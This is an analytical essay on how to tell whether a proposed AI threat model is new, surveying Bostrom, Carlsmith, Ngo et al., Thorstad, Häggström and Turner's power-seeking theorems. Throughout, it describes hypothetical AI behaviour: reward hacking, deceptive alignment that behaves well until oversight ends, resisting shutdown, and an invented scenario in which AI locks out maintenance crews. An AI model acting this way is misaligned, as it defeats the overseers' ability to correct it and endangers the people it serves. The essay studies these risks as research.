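# How to Tell Whether a Proposed AI Threat Model Is New: The Existential-Risk Literature as a Baseline

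## What a threat model is and what it is compared against

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct or harm it irreversibly in some other way. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, begins its short history of this worry with two fiction writers, Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Among computer scientists, Alan Turing gave warnings in 1951, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener attributed the danger to the difficulty of making "the purpose put into the machine" match what people actually want. I. J. Good added in 1966 that a machine able to improve itself rapidly might escape control.

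Philosophers and AI researchers have since turned these warnings into arguments detailed enough to check, and people keep proposing more. Some proposals describe a new danger while others restate an old argument in new vocabulary, and it can be hard to tell which is which. To tell them apart, we first need to define "catastrophe" and "threat model" and decide which earlier work to compare proposals with.

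### Existential catastrophe and its three endpoints

The standard definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts disasters by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. In the worst case, they would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" reduce what it could become. A horrible disaster is not existential if humanity could eventually recover, so Bostrom counts a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable risk.

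Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defined existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Many later writers use his wording, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out problems with two readings of "potential". If it means the best future still open to us, a permanent world dictatorship might destroy nothing, since the regime could always choose to build a wonderful society, even if it never will. If it means the expected value of the future, then finding out that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe, which is absurd. Neither Ord nor Carlsmith resolves this. A rough definition is enough for comparing threat models, as long as everyone requires the loss to be permanent.

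Three final states fit the definition: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. They differ a good deal in what a proposer has to show.

Extinction is the most demanding outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of every living human, so a disaster that kills billions does not count if some people survive. Humans live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so someone who argues that AI could wreck the world's institutions still has to explain what happens to the survivors.

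In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Even a collapse that lasts for centuries may still be recoverable. Bostrom suggests that recovery might fail because we may already have used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society would need to rebuild.

Permanent disempowerment differs from the others because nothing need visibly go wrong. Humans could be numerous and well fed yet have no meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, and no realistic way to regain it. Ord's own third category is an "unrecoverable dystopia", a civilisation stuck in a terrible form, which overlaps with disempowerment but is not identical to it. Disempowerment also covers several kinds of loss. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates domination (AI systems hold illegitimate power over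 people), incapacitation (people can no longer get food and shelter or build a decent daily life) and disenfranchisement (humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation). One of these can occur without the others. The general term "permanent disempowerment" also includes the case where one human dictator rules the world through AI. Nearly everybody would have lost power, though humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, since a human would still be deciding.

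Bales mostly sets aside the question of whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith treats the claim that it would be as a separate premise, the last of six, and admits that one could reject it. If the AI systems that took over built a good future, much less would be lost. Some people expect this because they think all sufficiently intelligent minds will converge on the right values, a hope that Carlsmith considers badly founded. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists further grounds for denying that a future without humans would be catastrophic. Perhaps the world is no worse if people who could have existed never do, or perhaps our successors would be wiser and more numerous than we are. Carlsmith says he is worried about *unintentional* disempowerment. Sharing power with AI may be right, in his view, but humanity should do it on purpose and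 with some understanding of what it is doing. This doesn't refute the philosophical objections, but it explains why someone fairly relaxed about AI successors might still object to having them imposed.

Whichever endpoint a proposer chooses, they need a separate argument that it would be permanent, and this argument is the easiest to omit. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses permanence to distinguish "strict" loss of control, with extinction as the leading example, from "bounded" loss of control, which people can ultimately reverse. Evidence that AI could do enormous damage establishes only the bounded kind. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. The proposer has to explain what would permanently prevent recovery.

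### Threat models

A threat model is a systematic account of a particular mechanism by which AI might lead to catastrophe, a definition that follows Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. The worry that "AI might kill everyone" is not a threat model, because it doesn't specify a mechanism. Bales compares threat modeling with the way NASA thinks about a space mission. NASA's engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve investigation or a fix, without trying to prove that any given failure will occur. Someone who offers a threat model is doing the same.

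In the slides for *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, divides a threat model into a development model of how we come to have a powerful AI system and a risk model of how that system leads to existential catastrophe. His examples show what happens when one of the two is missing.

The "utility maximizer" is an imagined AI that pursues one goal as hard as it can and so gathers power and resources and protects its own survival. Its risk model is clear and points to remedies, such as building systems that optimise only mildly or that learn their goals from human behaviour. But nobody has supplied a development model, an account of how engineers would come to build such a system, so nobody can say how likely it is. For large language models, or systems trained by trial and error through deep reinforcement learning, the development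 model is easy to supply because people are already building them. Shah finds the risk model missing for these systems, and without one it is hard to know what to guard against.

Shah's own attempt joins the two halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until they acquire general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as the start of a pandemic. The AI system adapts competently and continues to have a large impact, but it no longer does what people want. Shah insists that both halves must concern the same kind of AI, so it isn't enough to show that one kind is likely and a different kind is dangerous.

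Published work often falls short of this standard. DeepMind's safety team reviewed existing threat models in November 2022. Its *Threat Model Literature Review* praised Carlsmith's report for breaking its argument into separate claims but faulted it for having no development model. The team then set out its own threat model in Shah's format in *Clarifying AI X-risk*. The development model is a scaled-up foundation model (a large network trained on broad data) that developers fine-tune with human feedback. The risk model is a system that acquires the wrong goal, seeks power and hides the fact.

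The split helps in judging novelty because a proposal can be new in only one half. Suppose someone retells the utility maximizer story with a company's office assistant, built on a language model, as the system. The development model has changed, which might greatly affect how likely the story is, but the route from the system to the disaster is the same.

Threat models also rest on assumptions, and the proposer need not defend all of them. Bales distinguishes between arguing that certain claims about an uncertain future are plausible and assuming those claims to ask what would follow. A threat model of the second kind is conditional. His own, in which many separate AI harms interact until they add up to catastrophe, assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for humans to engage with, and that nobody builds AI agents with insatiable goals. His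 only argument for these assumptions is that together they describe a scenario worth preparing for.

This is legitimate and can be clarifying. Bales assumes there are no insatiable agents, which removes the best-known route to AI catastrophe, so any remaining danger must come from somewhere else. But a conditional threat model doesn't give an overall probability of catastrophe. If, to use invented figures, the assumptions have a 40 percent chance of holding, and the mechanism has a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe when they do, then this scenario contributes 2 percentage points to the overall probability. A reader who finds the assumptions far-fetched has a reason to lower the 40 percent but hasn't yet found a flaw in the mechanism.

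### What belongs in the baseline

The baseline is the set of published arguments with which a new threat model is compared. Its core is what people loosely call the formal literature. "Formal" can mean peer-reviewed, as Bostrom's 2002 article was. It can also mean that the author sets out the argument in numbered premises, so that a critic can say exactly which one fails. Carlsmith's report and Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper in academic philosophy, both have this form. Or it can mean that researchers define power mathematically and prove theorems about which actions preserve it.

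Peer review, numbered premises and theorems don't guarantee a good argument. Referees can miss problems. Numbered premises make a weak claim easier to spot but don't strengthen it. A theorem is certain only about the mathematical model it describes. Thorstad argues that both the leading informal argument and the leading theorem fail to establish that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

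Much of the influential work is not peer-reviewed. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. The threat models in DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* come largely from reports and online posts by researchers such as Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo, and the review itself appeared on the forum LessWrong. One of the models, by Shah, had no public write-up until the review described it.

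One reason is that AI changes quickly. Bales finalised his journal article in February 2025 and warns readers that AI will have moved on by the time they see it. Another is that the subject is young. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* traces the history of a field that is even younger than AI research, and that began as pure speculation and only gradually became rigorous. Bales also observes that the academic literature has explored the power-seeking threat model relatively well but has comparatively neglected other paths to catastrophe.

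So a baseline made only of journal articles would make some old threat models look new, mostly in the areas where academics have written least. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses influence step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. The forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likens one version of it to Christiano's earlier story of "going out with a whimper". It is debatable whether the two are close enough to make the later proposal a restatement, but someone who searched only the journals could miss the question.

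Forum posts are numerous, uneven in quality, and often not peer reviewed. A post is still good evidence that someone has already made an argument, although its existence isn't evidence that the argument is right.

### New, plausible and important

Whether a proposed threat model is new is a separate question from whether it is plausible or whether it matters. People often confuse these questions, so they may dismiss a proposal because it repeats an old argument, or worry about it because nobody has thought of it before.

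The first atomic bomb shows how a danger can be both new and implausible. Bostrom recounts that before the test there was some concern that the explosion might start a runaway chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. He calls this the first human-made existential risk. We now know that it was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk *at the time* because decisions have to rest on what people know when they make them. A judgment of plausibility can change as evidence comes in, but learning more physics did not make the idea any less original.

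Badly programmed superintelligence is the opposite case. Bostrom put it on his list in 2002, with the example of a machine that we ask to solve a mathematical problem and that turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Wiener had seen the underlying difficulty four decades earlier, so the threat model would not be new if someone proposed it today. Yet it led to the argument that AI systems with the wrong goals would seek power. Thorstad, a critic of that argument, reports wide agreement that it is one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI.

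Assessments of a threat model can also be mixed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls one version of the gradual disempowerment threat model "distinct and interesting" but is not convinced that it is plausible.

Importance is harder to judge than novelty. Every existential catastrophe has enormous stakes by definition, so Bostrom distinguishes between risks by how probable they are and how far our actions can change that probability. He lists destruction by a hostile alien civilisation as a risk, but says we can safely leave it to future generations because we can do nothing about it now. Bales claims only that his mechanism is plausible enough to investigate, and such a mechanism may still turn out to add very little risk.

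The list of dangers will also never be complete. Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, from sudden extinction to the slow erosion of everything we value, and gives each class a catch-all entry for "something unforeseen". New threat models should eventually fill those entries.

An assessor first writes the proposal down as a cause, a pathway and an endpoint, states its assumptions, and looks for its nearest predecessors in the baseline. The next step is to test whether the proposal still leads to catastrophe without the causes already known, and whether the danger would remain if the known remedies worked. The last step is to judge how plausible the proposal is and how much risk it adds.

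## The argument that misaligned AI would seek power

The most developed argument in the baseline concerns an AI system that acquires a goal its designers did not intend, then gathers power to help achieve it. Misalignment is the cause, power-seeking is the pathway, and human extinction or permanent disempowerment is the endpoint. In the simplest version, the system is a utility maximizer. Later writers have explained how ordinary training might produce such a system and have estimated probabilities for the steps, while critics have looked for a step that fails.

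### Two theses about intelligence and goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that a sufficiently powerful robot whose only goal is to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. More computers, energy and materials would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because a future version with a different goal would no longer be working toward chess. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives", meaning that any sufficiently advanced system will have them unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

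This argument draws on the expected utility theorem from economics. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could keep paying to move to a city she prefers, travelling in circles forever without ending up better off. According to the theorem, an agent that is safe from losses of this kind must behave as though it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score. Omohundro thought that an AI able to rewrite its own software would find such inconsistencies in its preferences and remove them.

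In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. A brilliant AI could therefore have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a hedonist who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We might well call this man irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

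The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence and keeping one's final goals unchanged. He dislikes calling these "drives" because an agent can have instrumental reasons to do something without having a drive to do it, as when people file tax returns. Carlsmith describes power as having more options. He gives a small example from a simulated game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran, in which the AI players learned to seize and lock down blocks and ramps, although their reward depended only on hiding and finding.

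The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. The forum essay *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then proceeding as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair for some presentations but not for Bostrom's paper, which says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligent system any particular goal. Showing that hostile AI is likely requires examining how developers actually give AI systems their goals.

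### How training could produce the wrong goal

Developers of modern AI mostly reward some behaviour instead of writing goals into a system. An algorithm then adjusts the system until it earns more reward. This can go wrong in two ways, which DeepMind's safety team calls the technical causes of the risk.

In *specification gaming*, the training feedback itself rewards unwanted behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people watched a claw through a camera and rewarded it for grabbing a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball, and people rewarded it. Ngo and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

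*Goal misgeneralization* can occur even when the feedback is good. The system behaves well throughout training but has learned a goal that differs from the intended one, and the difference shows only in a new situation. Ngo and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes that each required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key worked well. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it went on skilfully collecting keys that it had no use for.

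A system that skillfully pursues the wrong goal is different from one that simply becomes incompetent in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can help the incompetent system by improving its understanding of the world, but the same improvement will make the other system pursue its wrong goal more effectively.

In practice the two causes can be hard to separate. DeepMind's team counts feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. The team admits that, under this definition, a single bad judgment among a vast number of training examples makes the failure count as specification gaming, even if that judgment made no difference. The distinction rarely matters much for comparing threat models, since both causes leave a capable system with a goal that nobody intended.

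### Carlsmith's six premises

A capable system with an unintended goal does not necessarily threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power only to town A when it should also supply town B. People in town B may suffer badly, but the future of humanity is safe. It might not be if the AI hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted engineers trying to take it off the grid. Carlsmith compares ordinary accidents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up.

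His argument is about systems he calls "APS", for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their models of the world are also accurate enough to include what they could gain by having power over people. In the table below, each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the running product.

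| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, once deployed, than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
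| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will scale up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published his estimate of about 5 percent in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10 percent. Changing the third premise alone from 40 to 80 percent would move the result about that far. When he used low and high guesses for all the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He says his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

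His reasons are more useful than the numbers. The incentives premise could fail if collections of narrow, specialised programs can do most jobs as well as planning agents. He found the third premise especially hard to judge. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but a developer only needs one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and strong penalties during training might achieve a good deal. He also thought tests would expose many problems before release unless the system was hiding them. On the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that large, and it would still fall far short of disempowering everyone.

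Splitting an argument into many premises can bias the product of their probabilities downward, because people hesitate to put any single premise near 100 percent. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is only mildly reassuring, because he already had the first answer in mind. He also regards the product as a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if one of his premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

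The estimate for the first premise is the most dated, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own forecast. Someone who is now certain that APS systems are coming can set it to 100 percent. If the other five premises keep their original probabilities, the product rises only to about 8 percent. People who put the risk at 50 percent and people who put it at 1 percent must therefore disagree about something other than whether the technology will arrive.

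### The argument rebuilt for deep learning

Ngo and colleagues specify how the AI would be trained, which Carlsmith's report does not. Developers first train a large neural network to predict text and other data. They then fine-tune it on a wide range of computer tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the system's outputs and training makes the kinds they approve of more common. Ngo and colleagues argue that continuing this method up to human-level ability and beyond encourages the properties we should worry about.

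The argument begins with specification gaming, which can arise because human judges reward whatever *appears* helpful and harmless to them. To do well at realistic tasks, a system also needs situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge about itself, such as the fact that it is a machine learning system, how its developers train it, and what its supervisors are looking for. A system with this knowledge can behave well most of the time and exploit errors in the feedback only where nobody is likely to notice. If bad behaviour disappears after supervisors penalise it, they may have removed it, or they may have taught the system to be subtler.

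Ngo and colleagues expect a system to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward, and they describe three ways a bad goal could be. Judges might repeatedly make the same mistakes, so that convincing answers get more reward than truthful ones. The system might fixate on the feedback mechanism and try to raise the recorded reward by any means. Or a useful habit might become a goal, such as acquiring resources, which many tasks require. These goals could also apply well beyond the situations in training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A goal might similarly carry over from short tasks to very long ones.

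The last step is *deceptive alignment*, which means behaving well for instrumental reasons. A situationally aware system with a misaligned long-range goal has two reasons to score highly in training: its developers will be more likely to trust it and release copies of it, and the training algorithm will be less likely to alter its goal. Once the system detects that training is over, or that humans can no longer stop it, it has no more reason to behave well.

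These claims are more specific than the chess robot example, and so easier to check. For example, researchers can investigate whether a given model knows when it is being tested, or whether penalties remove a behaviour or only hide it. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge how much of their argument is conjecture, especially near the end, where they "speculate" that such systems could gain enough power to threaten humanity. They do not identify a particular route, but argue that very capable agents tend to be good at achieving their goals, and that deploying power-seeking ones would be an unacceptable risk even if nobody can predict how they would gain power.

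In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. In their view, developers grow these systems instead of designing them, so the systems' eventual preferences will be only loosely related to what the training rewarded. They compare this to the human taste for sweetness, which evolved because sugar supplies energy but which people now satisfy with sweeteners that supply none. They think very few such preferences would be best served by keeping humans alive and well. Developers would also have to get it right the first time, because they can only practise on systems too weak to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

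Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same cause, pathway and endpoint as the earlier versions. They add the claims that the outcome is nearly certain and that no available remedy would work. If they are right, the risk is at least several times larger than Carlsmith thought, and the policy that follows is very different. But they and Carlsmith describe the same mechanism and disagree about how likely it is.

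Published threat models already agreed a good deal about the mechanism in 2022, when DeepMind's safety team compared them. Five of them, by Carlsmith, Christiano, Cotra, Ngo and Shah, combined power-seeking with two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The team then asked its own members which story would be most likely if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe. They thought developers would need few further fundamental breakthroughs to reach human-level AI. They expected goal misgeneralization to contribute slightly more than specification gaming, and thought the trouble would probably start during fine-tuning with human feedback, because those tasks reward planning more than text prediction does. They also expected that researchers would struggle to read the system's intentions from its internal workings, and that important people would fail to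 understand the warning signs.

In a later comment on the post, one of its authors still endorsed this threat model but was unsure whether deceptive alignment would arise in large language models, and in particular whether they would be goal-directed enough. The author also suggested adding Soares's argument that honesty is hard to separate from general capability, so training a system to be more capable works against keeping it from deceiving people.

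### Would AI systems have stable, long-range goals?

The whole argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals. A robot that must fetch a coffee has a reason to survive until the coffee arrives, but no reason to take over the world. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists long time horizons as one of three conditions for the danger, along with the ability to plan strategically and incentives that favour seizing power.

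Omohundro's theorem implies that an agent must be consistent to avoid certain losses, but a consistent agent need not have a long-range goal. Its goal could be to have its work finished by five o'clock, for example. It also isn't obvious that trained networks maximise anything. Thorstad notes that many arguments for power-seeking simply assume that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising for them.

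Ngo and colleagues reply that they needn't claim much about existing networks. They only need goal-directed planning to become more common, and they expect this because planning is an efficient way to do long and complicated tasks, which are the tasks developers most want done. They also suggest that a broad goal may be simpler for a network to represent than a narrow one. "Follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions until next Thursday". I would give the commercial point more weight than the point about simplicity, but—

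and this matters more—neither of them shows that a system's goals would stay the same for years on end.

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that training could produce a system that plans well but never considers plans that involve seizing power, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they can see. He doubts it because such a system would have an accurate picture of the world, including all the ways power would help it, and would have to overlook them every time it made a plan.

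Whether an AI with a long-range goal would seek power also depends on its incentives. In the classic version of the argument, the AI is so much stronger than everyone else that it could take over easily and in many ways, and therefore has little to fear from failure. A weaker system might have the same goal and still do better by cooperating, at least while people can catch it and shut it down.

### One notion of intelligence or two?

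Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for misaligned AI seeking power uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept the first premise for *general* intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, and the second for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

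Müller and Cannon question whether one meaning could serve for both premises. They imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program that can supposedly work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To work this out, it must think about the world beyond the game. They ask why it would then never consider whether some things are more important than winning at Go. People revise their goals after reflection, and a machine that far exceeds us in every kind of thinking should be able to do so too.

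Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that an AI could reconsider its final goal but argues that it usually wouldn't change it. Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal. But if a stronger AI offered to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return for a change of goal, the machine would accept, because the deal would lead to more paperclips.

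This answers the charge of ambiguity, since every step in the machine's reasoning is instrumental. It does assume that the machine has a fixed final goal, and Häggström concedes that his defence is somewhat circular here. He also allows that the machine might reform itself if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who discovers them feels compelled to act on them. All three claims are controversial in philosophy, and the machine would have to reform before it did any harm. Even then humans might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour our survival. Häggström concludes that this possibility lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

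Häggström's argument is stronger, because being able to question a goal is different from having a motive to give it up. Müller and Cannon's objection is still useful against anyone who assumes that no amount of reflection could change an AI's goal. Real systems may have several conflicting goals, and it is hard to predict how reflection would affect them.

### Does catastrophe follow from misalignment?

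Thorstad grants that power is useful but separates three claims: (1) power would help agents with a wide range of goals, (2) a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it, and (3) they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but the argument for existential risk needs the third.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people pursue some power, but very few would want to rule the world. An AI with several goals might be similar. Being misaligned doesn't imply that it would disempower humanity, since a system that valued green-tea drinking slightly too much would also be misaligned. The argument works only if the system gives far too little weight to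 the disempowerment of humanity, or values something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh that loss.

Carlsmith had already considered the comparison with people. Few of us devote our lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Human moderation depends partly on how hard power is to get and what happens to people who try to seize it, and both would be different for a much more capable system. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that AI will be modest because people are, but it is less effective against the bank example, where Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with it and still declines.

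So much depends on whether AI systems will have scruples and whether these will hold. Thorstad is fairly hopeful. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, once imagined telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, only for it to give everyone tumours so that it could run more experiments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it refused on the grounds that its purpose would be to save lives. He takes this as evidence that systems with a rich understanding of morality won't interpret instructions so crudely. He adds that the standard examples of goal misgeneralization come from very simple systems and fall far short of catastrophe.

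However, Ngo and colleagues point out that the training algorithm favours whatever earns reward, and a system can understand its developers' intentions perfectly without adopting them. A deceptively aligned system would have given Thorstad the same answer, so the GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence about goals. It is decent evidence against the specific worry that a superintelligence would misunderstand us.

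Ngo and colleagues also doubt that some moral constraints would be enough. Suppose a system has learned to value both honesty and making money, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it searches through enough ways of making money, it will probably find some that are honest by its standard and dishonest by ours. Yudkowsky named this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. The problem gets worse as the system gets better at searching, so good behaviour in today's models is a poor guide to the behaviour of much stronger ones. But a loophole in honesty is very different from one that permits the disempowerment of humanity, and nobody has shown that one leads to the other.

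Carlsmith also expects that serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, and he cites human cloning as a technology that people have largely chosen to leave alone. These corrections might fail if capabilities improve too quickly, if safe systems cost more or perform worse than risky ones, or if misaligned systems behave well for years after release. Weighing both possibilities, he put the fifth premise at 40 percent, meaning he thought humanity more likely than not to keep control even after a trillion dollars of damage.

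Thorstad and Carlsmith therefore agree that the usefulness of power isn't enough to establish catastrophe. They disagree about how well the evidence supports the rest of the argument. Because informal arguments haven't persuaded critics like Thorstad, some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power.

### Recognising the argument under another name

The same argument appears under many titles. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) calls it the Problem of Power-Seeking. *Loss of control*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents it as AIs with long-term goals seeking power and disempowering humanity. Christiano writes about "influence-seeking" systems. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises Cotra's version, in which an AI named Alex learns to "play the training game" by seeming well behaved to the people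 who evaluate it.

Authors also divide the argument at different points. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table matching Carlsmith's premises with its own claims, and it lists a system's awareness of being an AI as a separate precondition. Someone who compared only the headings might think the two works describe different risks.

It is safer to identify this argument by its steps. A capable system pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Power is useful for that goal, so the system acquires it or resists losing it. When humans try to correct the system, it works against them, openly or secretly. A proposal that includes all of these steps and ends with humanity permanently out of control is very probably a version of this argument.

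In an invented proposal called "infrastructure capture", AI systems that manage water supplies learn to maximise uninterrupted service. They come to treat human maintenance crews as a source of interruptions, lock them out, and gradually take over the power stations and communications they depend on. The setting is new, but the argument is the same as for the chess robot, because the systems learned the wrong goal from training feedback and take control to prevent interruptions. The argument would not cover systems that merely neglected one district, like the electrical grid that served only town A, because they would not be seeking power. Nor would it apply if a general had ordered the systems to lock out the crews, because the goal would then be intended.

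Several conspicuous details don't make a threat model new. Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't require AI to improve suddenly, or one system to dominate the world. It doesn't require violence either, since a misaligned system could gain much of its power by selling people goods and services they want. The system also doesn't have to start out valuing power only as a means. If training often rewards acquiring resources, the system may come to pursue them for their own sake. This changes how the system acquires its goal, but it still struggles with humans for control.

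## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

The informal argument that power is useful for most goals leaves open how many goals would make power worth pursuing. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, keeping options open is optimal for most of the goals an agent could have. This often means avoiding shutdown.

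### Counting goals

Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a finite list of states the world can be in, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time, with later reward usually counting for less.

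Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. Suppose an agent must go left or right, and either way ends up in a final state that it never leaves. Going left leads to shutdown, while going right lets it choose among three other final states. The agent cares only about which final state it ends up in. If the rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going left is optimal with probability 1/4 and going right with probability 3/4. With 99 final states on the right, going right would be optimal with probability 99/100.

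Instead of drawing rewards at random, we can take any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, and assign them to the four final states in all 24 possible ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in six of these assignments, and in the other 18 the agent should go right. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense in their theorems, where they start with any reward function and count its reshuffled versions.

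In bigger environments nobody can list all the deals, so the proof uses symmetry. It requires the options on the right to *contain a copy* of the options on the left, meaning that if we swap the labels of some pairs of states, everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it could do on the right. In the example, we can swap shutdown with the library. This swap turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right, so goals that favour left cannot be in the majority.

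This pairing guarantees only that going right is optimal for at least half of the reshuffled goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the guarantee to three-quarters for a very similar environment and showed that more symmetries make the tendency stronger. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that dying immediately would be optimal for Pac-Man under perhaps one in a million reward functions.

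So far this is about which action is optimal. Turner and colleagues define *power* separately, as the average, over a distribution of goals, of the most reward the agent could get from a given state onwards:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward in s, γ is the discount rate, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the state with three choices has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. This equals the probability of going right only by coincidence, since another distribution would change the power but not the probability.

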